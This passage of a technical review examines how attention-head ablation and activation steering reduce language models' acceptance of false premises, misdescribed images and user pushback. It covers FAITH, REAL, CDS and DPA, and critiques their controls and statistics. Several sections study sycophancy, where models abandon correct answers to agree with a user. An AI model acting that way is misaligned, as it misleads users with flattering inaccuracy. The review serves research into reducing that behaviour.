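| Film: "What was the 1975 film X about?" | 64.8% | 77.0% | 48.1% |
| Film: "Who are the main characters in the 1975 film X?" | 76.6% | 81.7% | 26.3% |
| Prize: "For what specific contribution was P awarded Z?" | 77.4% | 66.1% | 10.3% |
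| Prize: "P was awarded Z for what specific reason?" | 77.4% | 78.3% | 2.4% |
| Prize: "Z was awarded to P for what specific reason?" | 77.2% | 81.3% | 4.4% |
| Prize: "Why was P awarded the Z?" | 76.6% | 79.2% | 46.8% |
| Random heads | 46.2% | 46.2% | 1.6% |
| None (unmodified model) | 46.5% | 47.1% | 1.6% |

In the 7B model, the heads transferred very well, so overfitting to the test questions is not a serious worry. Heads selected on the prize questions did almost as well on films as heads selected on the film questions, and only those selected on "What was the 1975 film X about?" did noticeably worse. Heads selected on the "main characters" template and on "Why was P awarded the Z?" gave identical scores on every film template, so the algorithm probably picked the same five heads for both.

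In the 13B model, the heads transferred well only to questions where the year comes after the title. When the year comes first, switching off the heads from three of the four prize templates gave between 2.4% and 10.3% correct answers, compared with 1.6% for the unmodified model. Yuan and colleagues describe the heads as strongly general, but their supporting table covers the 7B model, and the 13B results are in an appendix.

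The 13B results also suggest that the algorithm does not reliably find the best heads for the questions it examines. Switching off the heads it picked from the "main characters" questions raised accuracy on those questions to 23.8%. On the same questions, accuracy reached 46.5% with the heads picked from "What was the 1975 film X about?" switched off, and 42.4% with those from "Why was P awarded the Z?" switched off.

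Larger models may divide the work more finely among their heads. *Tracing Facts or just Copies* (2025) studies how models choose between a stored fact and a contrary claim in the prompt. It sets out to test whether heads suppress copying more in some subject areas than in others, and whether they become more specialised as models grow. One motivation is earlier work on a head that was closely tied to geography and generalised poorly to other subjects. Specialisation by subject could explain why some prize heads fail on films, but not why heads from one film template fail on another template about the same films.

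### What the silenced heads may be doing

Yuan and colleagues examined two of the heads they blame for the failure, the 23rd head in the second layer and the 16th in the sixth. Both attend mainly to the current token and its neighbours. The researchers conclude that such heads cause the error by failing to link the false year to the film.

This explanation can't apply to questions where the year comes before the title. A head can only attend to earlier tokens, so when the model processes "1975" in "the 1975 film Family Plot", no head can connect the year to the title, which comes later. Yet switching off the heads at those tokens raised the 7B model's accuracy from 41.7% to 65.1% on one of these templates and from 24.1% to 70.5% on the other.

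Another possibility is that silencing the heads weakens the model's representation of the year in the question. Llama 2 splits numbers into single digits, so "1975" reaches the model as four separate tokens, and something has to join them into a year. Early heads that attend to neighbouring tokens are well suited to this. Without them, the model may fall back on the year it has stored, much as it would if the question contained "XX". This explanation would hold whether the year came before or after the title. It would also fit the way Yuan and colleagues chose the heads, since the comparison with "XX" picks out heads that carry any year, true or false. A comparison with the true year would have better tested whether a head responds to the error.

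Nobody has tested this explanation, and it does not account for the uneven transfer in the 13B model. The comparison with random heads is some evidence that switching off just any heads would not work, but it is a weak control because about half of the heads chosen at random from the whole model come from the later layers, where the influential heads are rare. Random early heads that also attend to neighbouring tokens would be a fairer comparison.

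The patching procedure, as described, also seems hard to reconcile with its results. Information moves between tokens only through attention heads, so if every other head keeps its output from the clean run, what the swapped head writes at the year's tokens cannot reach the last token, where the model makes its prediction. Only the swapped head's output at the last token can change the result. A second-layer head that attends to neighbouring tokens should write nearly the same thing there in both runs, because the text around the last token is the same. Such heads should therefore score close to zero, but Yuan and colleagues found them among the most influential. The code may freeze less than the written description implies, for example only the attention weights and not the outputs. It is therefore unclear which route through the model the influence scores measure, though this doesn't affect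 the separate measurement of FAITH's effect on the replies.

### No test on true premises

Neither version of the FAITH paper tests the method on questions with true premises. Yuan and colleagues silenced heads only at tokens they knew to be false because they had inserted them. Someone using FAITH on real questions would have to find the false tokens first. A probe such as Wagner's can flag a suspicious question, but it gives one score for the whole question and so can't locate the false words. A user who already knew which words were false could correct the question or warn the model instead, and Yuan and colleagues did not compare FAITH with a warning in the prompt.

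FAITH would not need this knowledge if it silenced the heads at every date in every question, but this would be safe only if it did not harm the model's answers to questions with true dates. The scoring rule could not show whether it did, because any reply to a true-premise question would pass if it repeated the year in the question, even if the rest of the reply were worse. A proper control would check whether the model starts to dispute true dates and whether it gives less accurate answers.

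A test of switching off the heads would also need to include facts the model does not know. If silencing the heads makes the model rely on its memory instead of the question, it will help when the memory is right and the user is wrong. But when the user gives a true date the model never learned, silencing the heads could make the model replace that date with a guess. The FAITH datasets contain only facts that the model could state, so they can't reveal this problem.

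Some evidence suggests that heads of this type matter for ordinary answers. *ART* (Luo, Quan and colleagues, 2026) sorted the heads in the first two layers of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B by how evenly they spread their attention. It then masked different numbers of heads and tested the model on 200 questions from each of four datasets, which covered misconceptions, maths, logic and common sense. Masking even one head that attended to neighbouring tokens significantly reduced accuracy, while masking a few heads that spread their attention more widely made little difference and sometimes helped.

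One of the two heads that Yuan and colleagues examined is in the second layer and attends to neighbouring tokens, so it resembles the heads that Luo and colleagues found essential. FAITH silences its heads at only a few tokens, which should do much less damage, and Llama 2 may differ from Qwen. Still, FAITH removes some local attention, while Luo and colleagues added it by giving some evenly attending heads the attention pattern of a local one. This improved accuracy by 0.6% to 1.7% in most cases, including tests on the 7B Llama 2 model.

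### Exact patching and its cheaper estimate

The patching behind FAITH is slow because it needs a separate run for each head on each question. Testing all 1,024 heads of the 7B model on the 1,001 questions from one film template would take about a million runs. Researchers often replace this patching with attribution patching, which estimates the effects of all the heads at once from a single backward pass, the computation that finds how the output would respond to small changes in each activation. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined how far these estimates are from the real effects.

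Let M(a) be the score the model gives the right answer when a component has activation a, and let δ be the change that patching makes to that activation. Activation patching measures the real effect:

M(a + δ) − M(a)

Attribution patching estimates the effect of a change δ by multiplying it by the slope of M at the starting point a, which gives M′(a) × δ. This is exact if M is a straight line. If M(a) = a², with a = 1 and δ = 1, the real effect is 4 − 1 = 3, but the slope at 1 is 2, so the estimate is 2. The estimate ignores the curvature of M, which mainly contributes half the second derivative times δ². Here that is ½ × 2 × 1 = 1, exactly the difference.

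Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from how later parts of the network respond to the change, not from the component itself. They propose computing the missing term with one more backward pass. Dividing this term by the original estimate gives a reliability score, which is 1/2 = 0.5 in the example. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, a cut-off of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off.

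They compared estimates with exact patching on 14 combinations of model and task, in models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest real effects, the average error was 42% to 69% of the spread of real effects on tasks in which the model had to recall a fact, and 7% to 44% on the other tasks. The fact-recall tasks most resemble the one Yuan and colleagues used. The correction helped least where the errors were largest. On factual recall in Llama 3.1 8B, even a version that applies it in five steps, which takes more computation, reduced the error only from 53.2% to 48.7%.

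Errors of this size can change which heads a researcher blames. In GPT-2, on a task where the model must work out which of two people a sentence refers to, one head ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by the estimate, so a researcher who kept only the top 20 estimated heads would have missed it.

These findings do not undermine the choice of heads in FAITH, because Yuan and colleagues measured each head's influence by running the model with the head's output replaced. But the three-stage account of the false year's influence also relies on a straight-line estimate. It multiplies an attention weight by a slope to estimate what would happen if the weight dropped to zero. This estimate could be wrong for the same reason, and nobody has checked it against exact measurements.

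The errors also matter to anyone who wants to look for false-premise heads in larger models without using too much computing. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) suggest using a few exact measurements to work out how far to adjust the remaining estimates, since many components' errors on a single prompt have the same sign. This reduced the error by up to 26% across three behaviours, for the same amount of computing as checking only the largest estimates.

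Exact patching also has limits, because its result depends on what the researcher swaps in and what they hold fixed. It accurately measures the effect of replacing one head's output with that head's output on an "XX" question, but this replacement may not isolate the model's handling of a false premise.

### Combinations of heads and newer models

Yuan and colleagues list two limitations. They had the computing power only for models of up to 13 billion parameters, and they tested heads one at a time because there are so many combinations. The 7B model's 1,024 heads form more than 520,000 pairs alone. Two heads that do the same work could both score close to zero, since swapping one leaves the other in place. FAITH switches off its chosen heads together, but the algorithm that picks them never measures their combined effect.

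*RESCUE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limit in a different setting, maths and medical errors in Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. It gives an adjustable switch to each of many small units in the MLP layers, instead of working with attention heads. Training sets all the switches together, first to make the right answers more probable and then to improve the answers the model writes freely. Throughout training, *RESCUE* also tests the model on questions it already answered correctly, and rejects changes that lower its performance on them too much. FAITH has no such safeguard, but it could use a set of true-premise questions that the model must continue to answer normally during the search for heads.

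Liu, Yu and colleagues retrain only these units, about 1.4% of the total, rather than leaving them switched off. On a set of maths problems chosen for repair, this raised accuracy from 6.0% to 75.5%. Averaged over all their repairs, the models kept 99.4% of their original performance on eight unrelated benchmarks. The method has not been tested on false premises, and unlike FAITH, it needs corrected answers for retraining.

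No one appears to have published a replication of FAITH on a model newer than Llama 2. RESCUE cites it only as earlier work. The heads it identified would almost certainly not match those in another model, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary and each model learns its own arrangement. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) compares the heads that were useful to a probe for detecting made-up answers in three model families, and the same layer and head number rarely appeared in more than one. Within a model, about 0.5% of heads recurred across datasets, but most of the signal was spread over many others. Heads that help with detection need not cause the errors, so this result does not rule out a small set of causal heads like the one Yuan and colleagues describe.

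A replication would therefore need a new set of known facts and a new search for heads. Later researchers have searched for the heads behind related failures, such as accepting a wrong description of an image or giving in to a user's pushback, but these failures may depend on different heads.

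## Head interventions for misdescribed images and user pushback

A user can also misdescribe an image given to the model, or object to a correct answer. In both cases the model may have the right information and still write what the user seems to believe. Researchers have looked for attention heads behind each failure in newer models than the two Llama 2 models whose false-premise heads Yuan and colleagues switched off.

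### More objects than the image shows

In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) tested models that take an image and text together. In one example, the image shows three waterlilies, but the user asks the model to describe the four waterlilies. The image contradicts this premise, so the model doesn't need to recall a fact to check it.

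They used CountBench, a set of 491 images with known numbers of objects. They asked each model how many objects an image showed and kept only the images it counted correctly, much as Yuan and colleagues kept only facts the model could state. In the next prompt, they asked for a description but overstated the count by one to five. They used rules to extract the first number in each reply that the model did not deny.

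The three models, LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro, have about 7 billion parameters each. When an image had two to four objects, they usually gave the true count but repeated the false one in roughly 20% to 40% of cases, mostly when it was off by one. With more than four objects, they repeated the false count up to 80% to 90% of the time, however large the error. For example, one model described an image of nine cats as showing fifty-nine.

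Rudman and colleagues suggest that models give in to a false prompt when they are less confident in their own count. The probability that a model assigned to the right count fell as the number of objects rose. But the correlation between this probability and the model's response to the false prompt was 0.46 in Janus-Pro, 0.37 in Qwen2-VL and only 0.10 in LLaVA-OneVision, so confidence explains little of the behaviour in at least LLaVA-OneVision.

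### Finding the heads and removing them

The researchers tested each head by mean ablation, which replaces its output at every token with the average over all the tokens. For example, a head that writes (0.4, 0.1), (0.9, −0.6) and (0.2, 0.3) at three tokens would write (0.5, −0.07) at all three. The head then can't pass on anything specific to the number in the prompt. Unlike FAITH, mean ablation doesn't require knowing which words are false.

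They scored each head by ablating it alone and measuring the share of replies that switched from the false count to the true one, then ablated the highest-scoring heads together. This score is based directly on the model's written reply, whereas Yuan and colleagues scored heads by their effect on one predicted token.

| Heads ablated together | LLaVA-OneVision: replies corrected | Qwen2-VL: replies corrected | Janus-Pro: replies corrected |
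|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.0% | 38.9% | 31.2% |
| 3 | 72.4% | 67.1% | 65.1% |
| 5 | 73.7% | 66.9% | 73.2% |
| 10 | 83.1% | 3.4% | 77.9% |

Ablating ten heads in Qwen2-VL nearly eliminated the corrections, probably because it damaged the model's ability to write normally. The effect of a group of heads can therefore differ greatly from what their individual scores suggest. Rudman and colleagues chose three heads for Qwen2-VL and ten for the other two models. As a control, they ablated the same number of random heads from the same layers, which is a stricter control than FAITH's.

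| Replies to overstated counts | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false count: unmodified | 42.6% | 56.5% | 64.1% |
| Repeated the false count: random heads ablated | 37.8% | 54.6% | 58.3% |
| Repeated the false count: chosen heads ablated | 1.4% | 3.2% | 10.2% |
| Gave the true count: unmodified | 45.7% | 37.7% | 30.5% |
| Gave the true count: random heads ablated | 48.5% | 39.0% | 34.0% |
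| Gave the true count: chosen heads ablated | 77.8% | 70.7% | 70.9% |

The ablation removed the false count more reliably than it restored the true one. Replies that gave neither count rose from 5–12% to 19–26%. Some of these contained no number, and others apparently contained a third number, because in a separate breakdown 16–26% of replies after the ablation counted as incorrect, more than the share that repeated the false count.

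The side effects on other tasks were small. Accuracy on a neutral question about the number of objects rose by 4.4 points in LLaVA-OneVision and changed by less than a point in the other models. On two general tests of image understanding, no score fell by more than 1.7 points. The models also had to repeat a true sentence about an image, to check that they could still copy when copying was right. Qwen2-VL's score on this test fell from 100% to 96%, and the other models' scores did not change.

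The copying test is only a partial true-premise control. A fuller one would ask the model to describe three waterlilies in an image that shows three, and count how often it kept the right number. Rudman and colleagues gave the models such prompts but measured only the probability of the right count, written as a digit or as a word. In Qwen2-VL, the ablation lowered the word's probability by 32.6% and raised the digit's by 13.6%. In LLaVA-OneVision, the word's probability fell by 18%. The researchers use these figures to study the models' wording, but the figures may also mean that the ablated models repeat a correct count less readily.

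The same heads mattered when the prompt named the wrong colour, such as a purple banana for a yellow one. Ablating them reduced the share of replies that accepted the wrong colour from 99.0% to 4.8% in LLaVA-OneVision, from 79.7% to 20.3% in Qwen2-VL and from 85.2% to 44.6% in Janus-Pro. This is better evidence of generality than the counting results, because Rudman and colleagues do not describe a separate set of counting images for choosing the heads. But the colour prompts also began with "Describe the", so the test changed the misdescribed property from number to colour while barely changing the wording.

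### Shared heads and different kinds of copying

The most influential head was in the first layer in all three models. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL, both built on the language model Qwen2, shared their top two heads and five of their top ten, far more than chance would produce among hundreds of heads. This suggests that the failure comes mainly from the language model and not from the parts that process images, which differ between the two. Influential heads seem to keep their positions when developers adapt one language model into several products, but those positions would not carry over to Janus-Pro, which is built on a different language model.

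Heads in similar positions behaved differently. The top head in LLaVA-OneVision attended mostly to nearby text, like the two heads that Yuan and colleagues examined. The head in the same position in Qwen2-VL attended to both text and the image, and Janus-Pro's top head attended almost entirely to the image. None of them attended strongly to the number the model was writing, so the researchers draw no firm conclusion about how the heads pass on the false count.

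The ablation's effect on copying also differed between models. The researchers separated copying the false information from copying the prompt's format, such as writing "3" instead of "three". In Janus-Pro, the ablation mainly reduced copying of the format. LLaVA-OneVision copied less of both and shifted the most attention to the image. In Qwen2-VL, copying of the format rose from 40.2% to 54.0% on the colour task even as errors fell. On the counting task, however, the share of its replies that used digits fell from 28.5% to 4.5%, so the description of Qwen2-VL as copying the format more fits only the colour task.

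A head in the first layer receives the tokens before any other layer has processed them, so it can't use an earlier comparison between the number and the image. It probably helps carry details from the prompt whether they are right or wrong. That would explain why ablating such heads works for both counts and colours, and is also a reason to run the fuller control with correct counts.

### Giving up a correct answer

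Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied models that abandon a correct answer when the user objects. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. The researchers asked Google's Gemma-3-4B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B questions from TruthfulQA, then replied to each answer with a doubt such as "I don't think that's right, are you sure?". Unlike a false premise, this objection gives the model no alternative fact to copy.

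Gemma was right both times on 31% of the questions and went from right to wrong on 21%. It also went from wrong to right on 11%, so changing an answer is not always a failure. The flip rate is the share of initially correct answers that became wrong:

flip rate = right then wrong / right at first

This is 40.7% for Gemma and 51.7% for Llama. Genadi and colleagues trained probes on activations from the residual stream, the MLPs and each attention head to separate replies that gave in from replies that did not. They then used a probe's weights as the direction for steering the model away from giving in. Their baselines were random directions and a system prompt that told the model to stay truthful and not to agree blindly.

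| Intervention | Gemma: flip rate | Gemma: second answers correct | Llama: flip rate | Llama: second answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 42.6% | 51.7% | 37.2% |
| System prompt | 40.7% | 48.1% | 37.5% | 48.2% |
| Random direction, heads | 45.1% | 42.7% | 42.7% | 39.0% |
| Random direction, MLP | 42.6% | 45.1% | 44.7% | 42.0% |
| Probe direction, heads | 34.4% | 53.6% | 25.0% | 49.3% |
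| Probe direction, MLP | 43.9% | 39.6% | 44.4% | 39.8% |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 41.2% | 46.9% | 44.2% | 39.0% |

Steering the heads gave the lowest flip rate in both models. In Llama, a random direction produced about a third of that reduction, so the probe's direction accounts for only the remaining 17.7 points. Steering the residual stream reduced flips no more than random directions did, even though probes could decode the signal there almost perfectly. With the system prompt, Llama's second answers were nearly as accurate as with head steering (48.2% against 49.3%), and its first answers were more accurate (58.5% against 51.2%).

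The result for Gemma is fragile. Almost all the percentages fit a test set of 164 questions, a fifth of TruthfulQA. On that reading, Gemma's flips fell from 35 of 86 to 31 of 90, a difference that chance could easily produce. Llama's fell from 44 of 85 to 21 of 84, which is much harder to attribute to chance. In an appendix, Genadi and colleagues repeated the steering on a different split of the questions with a different AI judge. The number of correct second answers rose by 9.7 points in Gemma, but by only 3.6 in Llama, compared with 12.1 in the main experiment. (The appendix table labels these figures as sycophancy rates, but its column headings and the discussion fit accuracy.)

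Steering could also reduce flips by making a model less likely to change any answer, including wrong ones. In the published figures, Llama corrected about 25% of its initially wrong answers after an objection without steering and about 22% with it. Gemma's share rose from 24% to 39%. By this rough check, neither model seems to have become much less likely to correct itself, although the user's objection was always the same kind of vague doubt and never contained a correct argument.

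The gains were smaller when Genadi and colleagues applied the best settings from TruthfulQA to MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects, and to ARC, a set of school science questions.

| Flip rate | Gemma, MMLU | Gemma, ARC | Llama, MMLU | Llama, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 52.0% | 52.4% | 63.9% | 53.4% |
| System prompt | 52.1% | 53.8% | 58.3% | 49.6% |
| Random direction, heads | 53.8% | 52.6% | 61.9% | 51.8% |
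| Probe direction, heads | 44.4% | 51.5% | 58.8% | 46.7% |

Steering lowered the flip rate in all four cases, but by 0.9 to 7.6 points, far less than the 26.7-point drop for Llama on TruthfulQA. On MMLU, the system prompt worked slightly better than steering for Llama.

### An apology already on the page

The best probe on Gemma's residual stream reached 99.6% accuracy at layer 15, but it may have read the activations too late to show that they predict when the model is about to give in. Genadi and colleagues do not state which token the probes read. The two examples they print have the same question, first answer and objection, and differ only in the second answer. One second answer begins with agreement and an apology, and the other politely stands by the original answer.

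Because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, the two examples would produce identical activations until the second answer begins, and no probe could tell them apart before then. If the training data consisted of such pairs, the probe must have used activations from the second answer, where it could have detected the apology. The probes were already accurate in the early layers, which would make sense if they were detecting the wording. A detector meant to prevent flips would need to work before the model starts its second answer.

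The steering probably affects more than the apology. In one sample, the steered Gemma still apologised but kept its correct answer that *T. rex* lived closer in time to humans than to *Stegosaurus*. In another, it wrongly concluded that most Greek and Roman statues had a whitish, natural appearance.

Genadi and colleagues also compared the 32 heads with the most accurate probes to the 32 with the least accurate. While the model wrote its second answer, the first group attended mainly to the user's objection and the model's own apology. The researchers suggest that steering reduces the weight of this text. But steering changes a head's output, not where it attends, so the attention patterns do not show how steering works.

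### Truthful directions and resistance to pushback

Genadi and colleagues steered Gemma along Li and colleagues' "truthful" direction and found that both first and second answers became more accurate, while the flip rate hardly changed. These results are compatible because the flip rate counts only answers that were right at first. Suppose a model gets 52 of 100 questions right and abandons 40% of those answers after an objection, which leaves about 31. If steering raises the 52 to 60 and the model still abandons 40%, 36 remain, so it is more accurate after the objection without being any better at resisting it.

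The sycophancy and truthfulness directions had little in common inside the heads. Their average cosine was −0.22, with a spread of 0.12, and they shared about 32% of their 32 most predictive heads. The sycophancy direction points towards giving in, so the negative cosine means that steering away from sycophancy also pushes weakly towards truthfulness. Genadi and colleagues conclude that the two behaviours depend on related but largely separate mechanisms.

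A fix for one failure therefore needs separate testing on the others. ITI had already produced uneven results on Yuan and colleagues' false-premise questions. Genadi and colleagues give one example of their steering correcting something close to a false premise. When asked whether *Stegosaurus* lived in the Triassic period, the unmodified model said yes, while the steered model placed it in the Late Jurassic. They did not measure how often such corrections occur.

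Sycophancy alone may need more than one fix. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* separates agreement on verifiable facts from agreement on opinions, and tests whether probes and steering vectors built for one kind work on the other. Some models represented the two kinds similarly. In others, the representations were more distinct and interfered with each other, so steering against one kind could have unwanted effects on the other.

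A small set of components may not be enough either. In *Probing Bias Formation in Medical LLMs through Activation Steering*, Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz (2026) tested MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, on 1,273 exam questions. They added a hint that most colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer, which made the model abandon the right answer on 135 questions. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into many features with only a few active at once, to find the features that changed most. Suppressing those features corrected none of the 135 answers.

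Steering all of layer 29 corrected 21.9%, and choosing the steering direction by prompt type raised this to 29.2%. The features that changed most differed from layer to layer, and Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz conclude that the hint's influence bypassed the suppressed ones. They did not test attention heads, so a small set of important heads could still exist. With whole-layer steering, the model kept only 91.2% of its correct answers on questions without a hint. If that rate held for the whole dataset, steering every question would correct about 30 answers but spoil more than 30 in any model that got over 340 right.

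### Two ways of choosing heads

The results also depend on how researchers choose the heads. *REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the 48 heads that ITI selects in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the 48 that its own method selects. The two sets overlap very little, although both methods look for heads linked to truthfulness on TruthfulQA.

Where ITI uses a linear probe, REAL trains a more flexible detector for each head on activations from true and false answers. The detector works in three steps:

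1. An encoder compresses the activation, cuts the result into eight segments and replaces each segment with the closest entry from a learned list of 32. The activation becomes a sequence of eight codes.
2. One small sequence model learns which codes are typical of true answers, and another learns which are typical of false ones.
3. For a new answer, the detector takes the logarithm of how much more probable the codes are under the first model than under the second. The head's score is the AUROC of this number.

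Zhan and colleagues then steered the best heads along the same kind of direction that ITI uses. REAL also steers higher-scoring heads more strongly. They measured the share of multiple-choice questions on which the model gave the right answer the highest probability.

| Model | No steering | ITI | REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 25.5% | 27.4% | 34.3% |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 28.5% | 32.8% | 37.0% |
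| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 38.6% | 36.7% | 42.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 30.7% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.2% | 24.5% | 44.4% |

The largest improvement that Zhan and colleagues highlight, 81.5% over ITI, comes from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which ITI made much worse. REAL improved on the unsteered model by 4.2 points. Zhan and colleagues suspect that ITI fails on the newer models because groups of heads in those models share some computations, but they did not test this.

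In Llama2-7B-Chat, they tested the choice of heads separately from the steering strength. Steering 48 heads with equal strength scored 36.9% with REAL's heads and 32.8% with ITI's. Adjusting the strength for each head raised REAL's score by only 0.1 points, so nearly all of its advantage at that setting came from the choice of heads. When they steered all 1,024 heads with equal strength, both methods scored 17.8%, as expected, because both were steering the same heads.

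The choice of heads also affected the written answers. One TruthfulQA question asks which forbidden fruit Adam and Eve ate according to the Bible, which presupposes that the Bible identifies the fruit. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered that it was an apple, both without steering and with ITI. With REAL's heads, it replied that the text does not specify the fruit. An AI judge rated 76.1% of the unmodified model's answers truthful, compared with 57.5% with ITI and 80.6% with REAL.

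A more flexible detector does not always improve steering. Genadi and colleagues found a strong sycophancy signal in more heads with a non-linear probe than with a linear one, but steering with the non-linear probe worked less well. They took the steering direction itself from that probe, whereas Zhan and colleagues used their detector only to choose the heads and set the strength.

REAL ranks heads by how well they predict truthful answers, not by the effect of switching them off. Yuan et al. and Rudman et al. intervened on each head, but they used different models and different scores. Comparing the published lists therefore cannot show whether false premises, misdescribed images and user pushback involve the same heads. To find out, researchers would have to apply one selection method to all three failures in the same model.

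## Steering a model towards correction

Interventions on attention heads depend on finding the right heads. Chen and colleagues avoided that search by changing a model's whole activation at one layer. Their measurements on Qwen3.5-9B had suggested that the middle layers determine whether the model corrects a false premise, and that a task changes how strongly the model attends to the premise. They based one method on each observation. Neither requires retraining the model or knowing which premises are false. With the first method, Qwen corrected 58.2% of 134 false premises it had previously accepted, but its score on difficult exam questions fell from 77.6% to 61.0%.

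### Adding a correction direction

Correction Direction Steering (CDS) starts from pairs of prompts that contain the same false premise. One prompt gives the premise alone and leads to a correction. The other puts it inside a task and leads to compliance. For each pair, CDS takes the activation at the last token of the plain prompt and subtracts the one at the last token of the task prompt. It averages these differences over all the pairs and scales the result to a length of 1, which gives a direction d. At every step while the model writes, CDS adds a multiple of d to the last token's activation at one layer:

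h' = h + αd

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. In the first pair, the plain prompt gives (5, 1) and the task prompt gives (1, 4), a difference of (4, −3). In the second pair, they give (4, 2) and (2, 7), a difference of (2, −5). The average difference is (3, −4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives d = (0.6, −0.8). With α = 10, CDS adds (6, −8) at every step.

Chen and colleagues chose the layer and strength by trying several values on 20 prompts. The table shows the layers, with α fixed at 10.

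| Layer | 3 | 7 | 11 | 15 | 19 | 23 | 27 | 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premises corrected | 15% | 30% | 50% | 45% | 35% | 20% | 10% | 5% |

Each prompt accounts for 5 percentage points, so layer 11 beat layer 15 by one correction. At layer 11, a strength of 15 corrected slightly more premises (55%) than a strength of 10 but doubled the amount of repeated text, so they kept 10. A random direction of the same strength corrected 2 of the 20 premises, compared with 10 for the learned direction.

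Only the task prompts contain instructions about format, length and scope, so d also points away from those instructions. Steering along d might make the model more likely to correct an error, or it might make the model act as if the user had set no task. Chen and colleagues measured how repetitive the steered replies were, but not whether they still followed the requested format and length.

### Strengthening the claim's representation

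Dynamic Payload Amplification (DPA) needs no calibration pairs. "Payload" is the name Chen and colleagues give to the sentence that contains the false claim. The method works in three steps:

1. For each token in the prompt, DPA measures how much attention the last token pays to it in an early group of layers (3, 7 and 11 in Qwen) and in a late group (19, 23 and 27). It subtracts the early average from the late one.
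2. It marks every token whose increase is above the 35th percentile, which is about 65% of them. It then joins marked tokens that are at most two tokens apart and keeps the longest run.
3. It averages the activations of that run at layer 31, scales the average to a length of 1, and adds 70 times the result to the last token's activation at layer 31 at every step.

The run overlapped well with the payload. On average, 81.7% of the tokens in either were in both. But the payload is the whole request, such as the sentence asking for the Model S's features at its launch in 2008, not just the wrong year. DPA therefore finds the sentence the user wants answered, and none of the three steps depends on whether that sentence is false.

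Chen and colleagues suggest that the method carries the wrong detail to the final layer, where the model is more likely to detect it. This is hard to reconcile with the design, because layer 31 is the last. If DPA adds its vector to that layer's output, as the description implies, the only step left is converting that output into word scores. The vector is also the same at every step, so it favours the same words throughout the reply. This may lead some replies to open with a correction, which the model then continues, but no one has tested that explanation. DPA corrected 7 of 20 premises when it amplified the stretch of the prompt it would normally choose, and 2 of 20 when it amplified a random stretch of the same length.

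### Results on two models

Chen and colleagues compared both methods with four baselines on the 134 premises. The simplest baseline adds a fact-checking instruction to the system message. The others are ITI, DoLa and token-aware editing (TAE), an extension of ITI that adjusts the steering strength for each token. They also tested each method on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions.

| Method | Qwen3.5-9B: premises corrected | Qwen3.5-9B: MMLU-Pro | Llama 3.1 8B: premises corrected | Llama 3.1 8B: MMLU-Pro |
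|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.0% | 77.6% | 39.6% | 21.4% |
| Instruction | 20.5% | 78.9% | 38.1% | 20.6% |
| ITI | 12.7% | 79.8% | 20.1% | 10.0% |
| DoLa | 34.3% | 75.9% | 50.8% | 24.6% |
| TAE | 23.1% | 75.0% | 55.9% | 23.6% |
| CDS | 58.2% | 61.0% | 53.7% | 34.0% |
| DPA | 32.8% | 86.7% | 50.0% | 28.8% |

On Qwen, CDS corrected far more premises than any other method. DPA did about as well as DoLa in less than half the time and with less than half the memory. On Llama, TAE corrected the most, but Chen and colleagues found no significant difference among TAE, CDS, DoLa and DPA. TAE also made Llama's writing much more repetitive, raising the share of four-word sequences that occurred more than once in a reply from 3.7% to 22.8%. The share was 7.7% with CDS and 9.0% with DPA.

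ITI halved the number of corrections in Llama. This may be because it pushed the model into empty replies such as "I have no comment", which *IDEEA* (2026) finds can happen with both ITI and difference-of-means steering. *IDEEA* avoids many of these replies by clustering activations and choosing the direction that best matches each input, instead of using one direction for all inputs.

Chen and colleagues' two methods succeed on different errors. Of the 134 premises, 79 get a detail wrong about something real and 55 describe something invented. CDS corrected 60.8% of the first group and 54.5% of the second, while DPA corrected 43.0% and 14.5%. On the Model S question, CDS failed. The DPA reply included the correction that the car did not launch in 2008, but gave 2012 as the year Tesla first unveiled it, although Tesla had shown a prototype in 2009.

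### How far the comparison can be trusted

Qwen's baseline is 0% because Chen and colleagues kept only the premises that Qwen had accepted inside a task. Any change to the model could therefore only raise the score, so the gain of 58.2 points overstates the improvement a user would see on a mixture of premises. The 166 premises left out include many that Qwen had corrected inside a task, and they did not check whether steering spoils any of those corrections. They repeated the experiment with random sampling of words and got 56.7% for CDS, but they give no unsteered score under the same conditions. Llama's baseline of 39.6% is fairer because the premises were not chosen for Llama's failures. CDS raised it by 14.1 points.

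The scoring also differs between the models. An AI judge sorted replies into corrected, partial and not corrected, where a partial reply expresses doubt but still writes the requested text as if the premise were true. Chen and colleagues counted partial replies as corrections for Qwen but not for Llama, so some of Qwen's 58.2% are partial replies. They say the methods rank the same under both rules, but they do not report Qwen's scores under the stricter one.

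Overlap between calibration and test data is not a problem for CDS. Chen and colleagues computed the direction from 30 new pairs they wrote, none of them from the benchmark. They do not say whether the 20 prompts used to choose the layer and strength were among the 134 test prompts, but the correction rate would hardly change if they were. CDS corrected 78 of the 134 (58.2%), and removing 20 prompts with 10 corrections leaves 68 of 114 (59.6%).

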